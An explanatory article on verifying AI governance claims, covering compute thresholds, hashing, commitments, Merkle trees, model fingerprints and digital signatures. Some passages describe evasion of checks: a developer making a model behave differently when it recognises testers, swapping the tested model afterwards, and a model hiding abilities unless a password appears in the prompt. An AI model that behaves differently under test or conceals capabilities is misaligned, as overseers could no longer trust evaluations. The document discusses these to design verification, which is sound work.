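# Public-key signatures, hashing, secure boot and zero-knowledge proofs in verifiable AI governance

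## What has to be proved and what has to stay secret

Verifiable AI governance is the attempt to write rules on artificial intelligence that outsiders can check. A rule might require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or keep a state's AI projects below an agreed size. In arms control, verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) applies this United Nations definition to AI. Some of the evidence about missiles is visible from space, but nearly all the evidence about AI is inside the computers of the party being checked, which has reasons, often legitimate ones, to keep outsiders from inspecting them.

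Four technologies from cryptography and computer security may provide a way around this: hashing, public-key signatures, secure boot with attestation, and zero-knowledge proofs. People disagree about which of them to rely on and whether any of them would work.

### The two parties and a running example

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party that must show that a claim about its hardware, software or model is true, and the Verifier checks the claim. A Prover may be a company, or a government answering for the companies on its territory. A Verifier may be a regulator, a rival state or a customer. Under some treaties each state would be both. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes that the Prover wants to demonstrate compliance but will cheat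 wherever it can do so undetected. This assumption is needed because a scheme that works only on honest Provers is of no use to a Verifier who doubts them.

Suppose a regulator tested a developer's model in March, and in June the developer is selling access to a model under the same name. The developer has to show that the June model is the one the regulator tested, and that training it took fewer than 10^25 operations.

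A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the developer runs data through the model and adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. All of this runs on AI chips, which are processors built to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Each multiplication or addition is an operation, and "compute" usually means either the hardware or the amount of arithmetic it does. Baker and colleagues call AI work large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months.

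The claim about the June model matters because a developer can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and a developer short of chips might quietly serve a smaller, cheaper model.

### Compute thresholds in law

The figure in the example comes from the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and it classes models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave that figure in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Exceeding the threshold is legal but brings extra duties, including adversarial testing, incident reporting and protecting the model against theft, so a developer near the threshold benefits from coming out below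 it. The Commission can amend the figure. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, as tens of models were about to pass a threshold that dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

The United States had a higher threshold for a while. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reports had to cover safety test results and who held the weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their existence and location, and the order set the threshold for clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would pass the European threshold in 10^5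 seconds, or about 28 hours, and the American threshold of 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. Real clusters run more slowly, so training takes longer.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His own order of June 2026 instead uses classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether the model is covered, and developers may then volunteer for a government review before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Verifier may therefore care about operations in one jurisdiction and test scores in another, though neither is the harm itself. Baker and colleagues separate the problem of establishing that a training run stayed under some number of operations from the problem of showing that staying under it makes anyone safer, which needs its own argument even when the first is firmly established.

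### Why a self-report does not settle the matter

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer counts the operations itself. It may use any method whose result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the developer in the example reports 8 × 10^24 operations, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, even if the developer reported honestly.

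The compute count may start from the hardware in use or from the model's architecture, meaning its design. Deciding what to include also takes judgement. If the developer generates 100 synthetic training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. Compute spent on safety tests, on failed experiments that taught the staff something, or on training a parent model whose outputs the new one learnt from does not count. These rules are sensible enough, but a meter on the chips would not settle the total even if the Verifier had one, because the same arithmetic on the same chips may or may not count, depending on what the work was for.

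A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It must also provide technical documentation on request. Since 2 August 2026 these duties have carried penalties. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a model's recall, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request is itself an offence, as Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

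That is real leverage, but it mostly produces written answers, and a carefully written false answer looks just like a true one. The power to evaluate models helps with some claims, because evaluators can see how the copy they are given behaves, but they can't tell from this whether customers get the same copy. Baker and colleagues list problems with testing the public product instead. The developer may recognise the tester's prompts or IP address and make the model behave differently for the test. Testers can't see deployments that aren't public. Behaviour is also poor evidence of how a model was made, including how much compute went into it.

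Customers who use a large model over the cloud also have no guarantee that the answers came from the intended model, and they cannot feasibly rerun it at home to check. This problem is the starting point of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026).

### Four kinds of claim

The claims that a Prover might have to support fall into four kinds.

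| Kind of claim | An instance | The plain way to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: this is the same model or software | The June model has the same weights as the March model | Give the Verifier both sets of weights to compare |
| History: it came from this data with this much compute | Training took fewer than 10^25 operations | Give the Verifier the data, code and logs, and let it repeat the work |
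| Property: it got this result on that test | The model scored below the danger level in March | Let the Verifier run the test on the weights |
| Place or quantity: this chip is here, or there are this many | The training chips are all in the building the developer named | Let inspectors in to count |

Every entry in the right-hand column hands over something that the Prover would rather keep.

An identity claim compares two things that both exist, while a history claim is about a process that has ended. The words "fewer than" also make the history claim partly a negative claim, that no further training of this model happened anywhere else. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one, it may need to produce a great deal of evidence about everything else it could have been doing. Because the number of chips is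 finite, each chip whose hours the Prover can account for leaves less computing capacity for forbidden work, though this accounting misses any chips the Prover never declared.

Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's job similarly. The Verifier must check that declared models and their outputs arose as claimed, that they have the required properties, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. A cheater will exploit whichever check is weakest, so an excellent identity check does little for a Verifier that doesn't know how many data centres exist.

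None of this has to be proved with certainty. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Mittelsteadt quotes, considered verification effective if it caught any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. By that standard, a Verifier could probably tolerate missing a 2% overrun of the compute limit, but not a secret run at ten times the limit.

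### What the Prover wants to keep

The weights are the most obvious secret, because anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Baker and colleagues add algorithms, training data and user data. Customer traffic contains other people's secrets as well as the developer's. The code and architecture are also sensitive because they would help a competitor build something similar. Harack and colleagues note that even a data centre's address is sensitive for a military that regards the chips inside as a crucial part of its strength.

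A promise of confidentiality can protect some of this information. EU law, for example, requires the Commission to protect the trade secrets it obtains. But files can leak, and the Congressional Research Service warned that sensitive model details concentrated in US federal systems could become a target for attackers. Between rival states, a promise of confidentiality offers very little protection.

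Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff. The openness that would demonstrate a state's compliance also makes that state less secure. They say the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond what it is meant to verify, and how much the other side can already find out by its own means. An inspection would reveal nothing new if foreign intelligence agencies already had all the information.

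The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and an effective one would have revealed too much. The line between offensive and defensive biology is thin, so inspectors would have had to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including its trade secrets. States accepted the gap partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Harack and colleagues expect states to be less tolerant of such a gap for AI, given its potential strategic value, and think states may insist on robust verification before they sign any major agreement. If so, an AI agreement would face the same problem of industrial secrets, and states would be less able to leave it unsolved.

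Cryptography can limit how much a check reveals. Harack and colleagues argue that a mechanism that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might face no tradeoff between proof and secrecy. They call this ideal "verifiable confidential computing" and concede that real systems will only approximate it.

### The tools and the rival views

In the running example, hashing condenses the March weights into a short string that the developer can hand over at once. Any later change to the weights would give a different string. A digital signature ties a statement, such as "this string belongs to the model we tested", to the holder of a particular key. Secure boot lets a machine start only software whose signatures are valid, and remote attestation has it send a distant Verifier a signed report of what it is running. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the Verifier that a statement about hidden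 data is true, for instance that the March weights produced this June answer, without revealing anything else.

Opinions differ on which of these to rely on. Some would have the chips report their own state. Some leading AI chips already have the security features for this, and Harack and colleagues see potential for a rapid rollout. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error, but they also see severe security challenges. The obvious worry is that the party under suspicion has possession of the chips.

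Other proposals rely less on trusted chips and more on records. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the Verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the Prover must later show, on request, that its declared work matches the record. Anchuri and colleagues have the Prover commit to a whole computation and then open a few entries along randomly chosen paths. They chose sampling because, by their estimate, a mathematical proof of all of it would take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. Supporters of full proofs accept the proving time, or expect it to fall, because they then don't have to trust the Prover's hardware.

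Verification can instead rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage, which need little new technology. Baker and colleagues count these as three of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside features of the chips themselves, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure things like power use. They prefer to combine the layers, but they expect determined cheats to be able to get round the technical ones until research and infrastructure are much further along, so for now verification depends mostly on people.

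## Hashing: fixing data without revealing it

Hashing is the simplest of the four technologies, and the other three build on it. A hash function is a fixed, public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash or digest. The same data always give the same hash, and the procedure uses no key or secret, so anyone who has the data can recompute the hash and compare.

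The check digit on a bank card works a little like this. It catches typing errors, but anyone can make up another number that passes. A cryptographic hash function has to withstand people who are trying to cheat. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, lists three properties that such a function should have:

- Preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
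- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash.

SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, produces a 256-bit output. There are vastly more possible inputs than the 2^256 possible outputs, so collisions must exist in enormous numbers. The function is secure only in the sense that nobody can feasibly find one.

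### Why collisions are the easier target

An attacker who wants an input with one particular SHA-256 hash, and knows no weakness in the function, can only keep trying inputs. Each try succeeds with probability 1 in 2^256, so the attack takes about 2^256 tries. A collision is easier to find because any two different inputs with the same hash will do. After q tries there are about q²/2 pairs to compare, so a match becomes likely once q is near 2^128. Similarly, in a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, but it takes about 250 people to have an even chance of finding someone born on one particular day.

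Computing 2^128 hashes, or about 3.4 × 10^38, would take a facility running at 10^21 hashes a second some 11 billion years. These figures assume ordinary computers, and quantum computers would lower some of them. Finding a second preimage for a long file takes between 2^128 and 2^256 hashes, because SHA-256 passes through an intermediate value after each piece of the file and an attacker can try to match any of these. By NIST's formula, the number of hashes needed for an 810 GB file drops from 2^256 to about 2^222, which makes no practical difference.

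Which property a Verifier needs depends on who made the data. A collision attacker gets to choose both messages, as Bonner and Goldman (2026) point out in the mailing-list exchange *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*. The developer in the running example is in this position. If it could find collisions, it could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same hash before March, submit the harmless one for testing and serve the other in June. An outsider who wanted to swap the tested weights for a doctored copy would have to find a second preimage, which is harder. A Verifier who distrusts the Prover therefore needs collision resistance, the easiest of the three properties to break.

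### From 810 GB to 32 bytes

Suppose the developer's model has 405 billion weights and each takes up two bytes, which makes a file of 810 GB. SHA-256 handles it in the following way, according to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012):

1. Add a single 1 bit to the end of the file, then zeros, then the file's length as a 64-bit number, so that the total is a multiple of 512 bits. The message "abc" has 24 bits, so it gets the 1, then 423 zeros and the length, and fills exactly one block.
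2. Cut the result into blocks of 512 bits, or 64 bytes. The weights fill 12,656,250,000 blocks, and the padding adds one more.
3. Set up a running value of 256 bits, in the form of eight 32-bit words. The starting words come from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers, which makes it hard to suspect the designers of choosing them to plant a weakness.
4. Mix the first block into the running value in 64 steps. Each step computes two new words from the old ones, a word derived from the block and a constant, and moves the other six words along one place. Then add the result to the running value as it stood before this block.
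5. Do the same with every other block in order. The running value after the last block is the hash.

The whole file takes about 810 billion steps. A processor hashing 2 GB a second would finish in just under seven minutes. The running value never grows, so the result is 32 bytes, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters.

Because each block's result feeds into the next, a change anywhere in the file alters every result from that point on. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the "h" changes only one bit in the usual encoding, but the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

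### Functions that failed

Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is collision-resistant. People trust it because years of attacks have failed, but earlier hash functions were trusted for the same reason and were later broken. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu published a method for finding collisions in MD5, which was then very widely used. That same year, researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, a standard since 1995, and in 2006 NIST urged users to move to the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. In 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

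SHA-1 has been phased out slowly. NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013 and does not plan to finish removing it from other uses until the end of 2030, 25 years after the warning. NIST still rates its preimage resistance at the full 160 bits, the length of a SHA-1 hash, but puts its collision resistance below 80 bits. A SHA-1 hash recorded in 1998 is therefore still good evidence about a file from 1998, because nobody then could have prepared a colliding pair. A SHA-1 hash that a suspect party supplies today is much weaker evidence, because that party could have prepared such a pair.

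Cryptographers test SHA-256 by attacking versions with fewer than its full 64 steps. A theoretical attack reached 31 steps in 2013, and the record stayed there for more than a decade, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*. In 2024 *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* presented an actual pair of colliding messages, which took 1.2 hours to find with 64 threads. Zhang and colleagues then reached 37 steps. In June 2026 Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, reached 38 steps with a complexity of 2^104.3 and lowered the complexity for 36 steps to 2^58.1, which is low enough for someone to carry out the attack. (The 39 steps in the title refer to SHA-512, a related function with a longer hash.) The record has quickly risen by seven steps after the long standstill,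 but the best attack is still 26 steps short of full SHA-256.

### Commitments

A hash can also fix a fact that its owner wants to keep private for now. Suppose the model scored 73 out of 100 on the March test. The developer doesn't want rivals to know the score, but the regulator wants to be sure that nobody can change it later.

Publishing the SHA-256 hash of "73" would be a mistake. A rival could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches, in well under a second. Preimage resistance doesn't help here, because it concerns hashes whose inputs an attacker has no good way to guess. The remedy is to mix in a random string, known as a salt:

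1. The developer picks a random salt r of 32 bytes and keeps it secret.
2. It joins r and "73", hashes the result and publishes the hash. This is the commitment.
3. To open the commitment later, it reveals r and "73", and anyone can repeat the hash and compare.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) defines the two properties that a commitment needs: hiding, which means it reveals nothing about the committed value, and binding, which means its owner cannot open it to a different value. The salt provides hiding, because the rival now also has to guess r out of 2^256 possibilities. This assumes that SHA-256 leaks no partial information about its input, which is a slightly stronger assumption than preimage resistance. Binding comes from collision resistance, because to pass off the score as 41, the developer would need another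 salt that gives the same hash with "41".

The salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise a developer could commit to a salt ending in 7 followed by the score "3", and later claim that the 7 was part of the score, making it 73. The hash would still match because the joined string is the same.

Verifiers can also make commitments. A tester that commits to its questions before receiving the model can later show that it didn't write them to favor or disadvantage that model.

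An unsalted hash of the weights lets anyone who already has a candidate file confirm that it matches, even though nobody could guess 810 GB of weights. If the developer's product were secretly another company's openly published model, a rival could find out by hashing the public file. Anyone could also tell that two products run on the same weights if their unsalted hashes match. Some regulators might want this information to be public. If it should stay private, the developer can salt the hash and give the salt only to the tester.

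For very high stakes, Harack and colleagues suggest making several commitments to the same data, each with a different hash function. Someone trying to cheat would then need a single pair of files that collides under every function, so the commitment stays binding as long as one function remains collision-resistant. However, one leaky function is enough to expose the data. They therefore limit the suggestion to modern, well-designed functions, because flaws in some older ones could in theory let the Verifier learn something from the commitment.

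### Merkle trees

With a single hash of the whole file, a Verifier who wants to check one small part of the weights needs all 810 GB. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, removes this problem by hashing the parts separately and then hashing the hashes together in pairs until only one, called the root, is left.

Suppose the weights come in four files, and a toy hash function gives them the two-digit hashes 12, 47, 85 and 31. We combine two hashes by adding three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits.

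- Files 1 and 2: 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, so the hash of the pair is 65.
- Files 3 and 4: 3 × 85 + 7 × 31 = 472, so the hash of the pair is 72.
- Root: 3 × 65 + 7 × 72 = 699, so the root is 99.

In March the developer gives the Verifier only the root, 99. In June the Verifier asks for file 3. The developer hands over the file and two hashes, 31 for the neighbouring file and 65 for the other pair. The Verifier hashes file 3 to get 85, combines 85 with 31 to get 72, and combines 65 with 72 to get 99, which matches the root. If the developer had altered the file so that its hash was 86, the Verifier would have got 75 and then 20 instead of 99. The Verifier never sees the other three files.

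Anyone could cheat this toy function with a little algebra, but the procedure is the same with SHA-256. Doubling the number of pieces adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. If the developer cuts the weights into 2^20 pieces (about a million), each piece is about 772 kB, and a proof that one of them belongs to the model needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A tree is also faster to build than a single hash of all the weights, because many processors can hash different pieces at once.

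The proof for one piece reveals the hash of its neighbour, so pieces that can be guessed, such as test scores or short customer messages, each need their own salt. The function should also mark single pieces and pairs differently, because otherwise a cheat could present the two joined hashes of a pair as a piece of original data.

With one root, a Prover can commit to a huge set of records and later open only the few that the Verifier picks. Harack and colleagues value this because a very small disclosure can support a claim about far more data. However, the proof shows only that an item is in the tree. If the leaves are the documents in a training set, the developer can prove that it declared a given document, but it could also have trained on documents that it left out of the tree. If the leaves are sorted, the developer can also prove that a particular document isn't in the declared set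 by showing the two neighbouring leaves it would fall between, but this doesn't rule out a copy with one comma moved, which would count as a different document.

### Hash chains and public logs

Training produces records over weeks or months, and the Verifier wants to know that nobody has rewritten them. In a hash chain, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the developer logs its training run every hour, recording the number of operations so far and a hash of the current weights. If it later changes entry 500, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Updating entry 501 to match changes its hash too, and so on to the end of the chain. A Verifier who holds only the latest hash can therefore detect a change to any earlier entry.

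A developer that keeps the whole chain to itself can rewrite it undetected, so someone else has to hold an old hash. An append-only public log makes this possible. Its operator collects entries from many parties in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes the root. Anyone who kept an old root can check that the new tree only adds to the old one. In the toy example, if four more files are added, the new root combines the old root, 99, with the hash of the four new files. The Verifier needs only that one extra hash to check that the first four entries are still in place.

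Web browsers already depend on such logs. Certificate Transparency records the digital certificates that identify websites, so that site owners can notice certificates they never requested. The known weak point is that an operator can show different versions of the log to different people. Observers detect this by comparing the roots they received.

For the developer in the example, a log entry from March would show that the weights existed by March and that nobody has altered the record since. The log gives less support to the compute claim, because a chain of hourly entries is unbroken even if the operation counts in it are false, and a training run that was never logged leaves no gap. But the developer must commit to its account before it knows which entries a Verifier will examine, and a false account has to stay consistent with any other evidence that turns up.

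### The March fingerprint

To make the identity claim checkable, the tester hashes the tested weights in March and records the 32-byte hash with the results. In June, anyone who has the served weights can hash them and compare the two hashes. A match means, for practical purposes, that the two files are identical bit for bit.

Harack and colleagues call such a hash a model fingerprint. They describe a model registry that would list it along with the model's maker, its evaluations and their results, and the total compute used to make it, including the compute used for any earlier models it was built from. They suggest a similar registry for training algorithms, with a hash of the code and the name of its owner. An agreement could then require owners to publish the code after some years, and the hash would show whether the published code was the code they had registered. Mittelsteadt's report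 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to military drones. Inspectors check that no AI in a drone can control its weapons, then use a hash of the approved software to detect later tampering.

The parties have to agree on exactly what to hash. The same weights saved in a different order or file format give a different hash. A product's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, its content filters and the code that runs it, so a developer could switch off the filters without changing the hash of the weights. The tester should record hashes of those components too.

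The harder problem is that customers, and usually regulators, never receive the June weights, so the developer can keep the March file on a disk, hash it correctly whenever anyone asks, and serve a different model. A customer or regulator could send a fresh random number and ask for the hash of that number joined to the weights, which would stop the developer from reusing an old answer. But hashing the full file takes minutes, which is long enough for the developer to fetch the March file from the disk.

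Harack and colleagues sketch a faster challenge. A chip would have about 50 milliseconds to answer, using a randomly chosen part of the model's weights. Loading a model into memory takes at least seconds, so a correct answer would suggest that the model was already there. The Verifier would challenge all declared chips at once so that one could not answer for another, and a neutral data centre with a copy of the model could check the answers afterwards. Nobody has yet designed a challenge that meets these requirements, and such a challenge would not test chips that the developer had not declared.

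### Same data, unknown behaviour

If a model's hash in June matches its hash from March, the March test results still apply, but anything the tests missed is also still there. Harack and colleagues describe a model that hides most of its abilities unless the user's prompt contains a password. If the tester didn't find the password in March, the June hash will still match, and the model will still have the hidden abilities.

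When the hashes differ, the Verifier learns even less. The weights in the example contain about 6.5 trillion bits, and changing any one of them produces an unrelated hash. The hash changes whether a developer fixes a small fault, compresses the model by rounding its weights, or removes its safeguards through fine-tuning. The new hash doesn't show which of these happened, or that the new model descends from the old one. An honest developer that updates its model weekly would need a new test, or at least a new explanation, each time.

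Hashes work well when the Prover wants a match and badly when it wants to avoid one. A list of approved models can consist of hashes, since a developer has an incentive to serve the approved file unchanged. Hashes don't work for a list of banned models, because a developer can flip one unimportant bit in a banned file and its hash will no longer match.

The same problem arises with photographs. Balan and colleagues explain that C2PA, an industry standard for recording where images come from, ties the record to the image in two ways. A "hard binding" is a cryptographic hash, which no longer matches once someone crops or resizes the picture. A "soft binding" is an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content, and can still identify the picture after such changes. A soft fingerprint for models would have to identify a fine-tuned or compressed copy even when its owner was trying to disguise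 it. Harack and colleagues treat this as a very different problem from hashing, but one worth solving because some rules depend on whether two models are substantially different.

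## Public-key signatures: tying a statement to a key

The hash recorded in March identifies the file that the tester examined, but not who recorded the hash. The developer could write a test report with any hash and any score and put the tester's name at the top. A digital signature prevents this. It is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check.

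An older method, the message authentication code, uses one secret key that both sides share. If the tester and the developer shared one, each could be sure that a report came from the other. Neither could convince anyone else of this, though, because either could have computed the code. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976 to use two keys instead, a private one for signing and a public one for checking. The recipient of a signed report can then show it to a third party as evidence of who signed it. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), the US government's standard, calls this non-repudiation, because the signer can't easily disown the report later.

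### Three algorithms and one definition

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

1. Key generation uses random numbers to produce a private key and a matching public key.
2. Signing takes the private key and a message and produces a signature.
3. Verification takes the public key, a message and a signature, and answers yes or no.

The signature depends on both the message and the key, so nobody can reuse it on a different report, as they could with a scanned handwritten signature.

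A forger may find a way to produce signatures without learning the private key, so a scheme can be insecure even if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. The definition of security that cryptographers now use comes from *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988). The forger may ask the real signer to sign any messages it likes, and may choose each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. The forger wins by producing a valid signature on even one message that the signer never signed, even if that message is gibberish.

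CS 161's *Digital Signatures*, a chapter of course notes from the University of California, Berkeley, gives rough numbers for when a signature scheme is insecure. A scheme is insecure if a forger who collects 2^40 signatures (about a trillion) and performs 2^80 steps of computation has at least a 1 in 2^40 chance of succeeding.

This is reasonable because some signers do sign what strangers give them. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a notary. A model tester is in a similar position, because the developers who submit models partly determine which statements the tester signs.

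### RSA with small numbers

RSA, named after its 1977 inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is the easiest scheme to work by hand. It uses remainders, where "a mod n" means the remainder from dividing a by n.

The tester picks two prime numbers, 61 and 53, and multiplies them to get n = 3233. It also picks an exponent, e = 17. The public key is the pair (3233, 17). The private key is another exponent, d = 2753, which the tester calculates from the primes so that 17 × 2753 is one more than a multiple of (61 − 1) × (53 − 1). By Euler's theorem, raising a number to the power 17 and then to the power 2753, or in the reverse order, gives the original number mod 3233.

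Suppose a toy hash function turns the tester's report into the digest 2790. To sign, the tester computes 2790^2753 mod 3233, which is 65. To check the signature, anyone can compute 65^17 mod 3233 by repeated squaring:

- 65^2 = 4225, which leaves 992
- 65^4: 992^2 leaves 1232
- 65^8: 1232^2 leaves 1547
- 65^16: 1547^2 leaves 789
- 65^17: 789 × 65 leaves 2790

The result matches the digest, so the signature is valid. If the developer changed the score in the report, the digest would change, and 65 would no longer match it.

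Anyone can factor 3233 and then calculate d. In the CS 161 version, each prime has 1,024 bits, so n has about 617 digits, and no known method for ordinary computers can factor a number that large in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could, which is why replacements for RSA exist.

### Hashing and padding before signing

RSA signatures can be forged, even with large primes, if the tester signs messages directly as bare numbers. A forger could pick the signature first, say 2, and use only the public key to compute 2^17 mod 3233 = 1752. The number 2 is then a valid signature on the message 1752. The LibreTexts chapter *Digital Signatures* also points out that the square of a valid signature is a valid signature on the square of the message. Given the signature 65 on 2790, anyone can square both numbers mod 3233 to find that 992 is a valid signature on 2269.

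Hashing the report before signing it defeats both tricks, provided the hash is long enough. The forger would have to find a report whose digest is 1752 or 2269, which for SHA-256 means finding a preimage. Hashing also lets the tester sign a file of any size, because the RSA step only handles the digest. But the signature is then only as secure as the hash function, because if two reports have the same digest, a signature on one is also a signature on the other.

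Padding then extends the digest to the full length of n in a fixed format. A SHA-256 digest has 256 bits and n has 2,048, so an unpadded digest would be a relatively small number. Small numbers are more likely to break up into small factors, and a forger with signatures on enough such digests could multiply those signatures to make a new one. In one common format, each digest has exactly one padded form, so only 1 in 2^1792 of the possible numbers is correctly padded, and multiplying old signatures will practically never produce a signature on one of them.

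### Signing is not encrypting with the private key

Many explanations describe signing as encrypting the hash with the private key and checking as decrypting it with the public key. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even has a signing function called `RSA_private_encrypt`, which FreeBSD's manual page now marks as deprecated.

The description of signing as encryption has some basis in textbook RSA, where encryption raises a number to the power e and decryption raises it to the power d. Signing also raises a number to the power d, so it would be more accurate to call it decryption. *PKCS #1* (Moriarty, 2016), the main technical specification for RSA, defines these two operations identically and distinguishes them only by purpose. In practice, however, RSA pads messages differently for encryption and for signing. A signature also hides nothing, since anyone with the public key can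 check it, so a developer who signs its model weights does not thereby keep them secret. Most elliptic-curve signatures have no step that resembles decryption.

Signing with RSA without hashing or padding can be dangerous because it is the same calculation as decrypting. Suppose a customer encrypts the secret number 65 with the toy public key and sends the result, 65^17 mod 3233 = 2790. An eavesdropper asks the key's owner to sign 2790 this way and gets back the secret, 65. Moriarty recommends using each RSA key pair in only one scheme.

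### Elliptic-curve signatures

The 2023 US standard also approves two schemes based on elliptic curves, ECDSA and EdDSA. An elliptic curve here is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Everyone uses the same starting point G. The private key is a large number k, and the public key is the point P = kG, meaning G added to itself k times. There are shortcuts for computing P from k, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to get back from P to k. To sign a message in EdDSA:

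1. The signer takes a new secret number r and computes the point R = rG.
2. It hashes R, P and the message together to get a number c.
3. It computes s = r + ck. The signature is R and s.

The Verifier recomputes c and checks that sG = R + cP. This holds for an honest signature because sG = rG + ckG. The secret r hides k, so the signer must never use the same r for two different messages. If the signer does, subtracting one s from the other cancels r and leaves an equation that anyone can solve for k. Sony made this mistake with ECDSA, and in 2010 hackers worked out the key it used to sign PlayStation 3 software. EdDSA avoids the problem by deriving r from the private key and the message. In its most common version, the public key is 32 bytes and the signature is 64 bytes, compared with 256 bytes for a signature with a 2,048-bit RSA key. The small size helps when thousands of chips have to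 sign reports regularly.

### Certificate chains

All these checks assume that the Verifier has the right public key. Otherwise, the developer could generate its own key pair, present the public key as the tester's, and sign any statement in the tester's name. Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications* lists what the Verifier should establish before relying on a key, including whether the key is mathematically valid, whether its claimed owner has the private key, and who that owner is.

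The Verifier could collect one tester's key in person, but this doesn't work for 100,000 chips. The usual solution is a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular owner. Whoever signs the certificate needs a trustworthy key too, so certificates form a chain that ends at a root key, which the Verifier already has and has decided to accept.

Suppose an AI chip has its own private key, installed at the factory, and signs a report. The Verifier receives the report with two certificates and works upwards:

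1. It checks the signature on the report with the chip's public key.
2. It takes that key from the chip's certificate, and checks the signature on the certificate with the public key of the manufacturer's issuing office.
3. It takes the office's key from the second certificate, and checks that certificate with the manufacturer's root key.
4. It confirms that this is the root key it already had, that no certificate has expired, and that the issuing office had permission to issue certificates.

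Without the last condition, any chip could use its own key to issue certificates for chips that don't exist. The middle link lets the manufacturer keep its root key offline in a vault and take it out only rarely. The links can use different algorithms. Balan and colleagues note that RSA and ECDSA signatures are interchangeable in X.509, the usual format for certificates.

The whole chain depends on the manufacturer. Whoever controls the root key can certify a chip that doesn't exist, or software that imitates a chip. An American regulator may accept a root key held by an American chipmaker, but a rival state has much less reason to.

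### Revocation

If a key leaks or the issuer makes a mistake, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires by adding its serial number to a signed public list. This works only if Verifiers check a recent list. For years most web browsers accepted a certificate if the revocation server didn't answer, so an attacker who could block the connection to that server could keep using a revoked certificate.

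Revoking a root is harder because no key is above it in the chain, so each Verifier has to delete it. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, issued hundreds of false website certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's roots, and the company was bankrupt by September. Verifiers would probably be very reluctant to remove a large chipmaker's root, because every chip certified under it would no longer be trusted, including those of honest developers.

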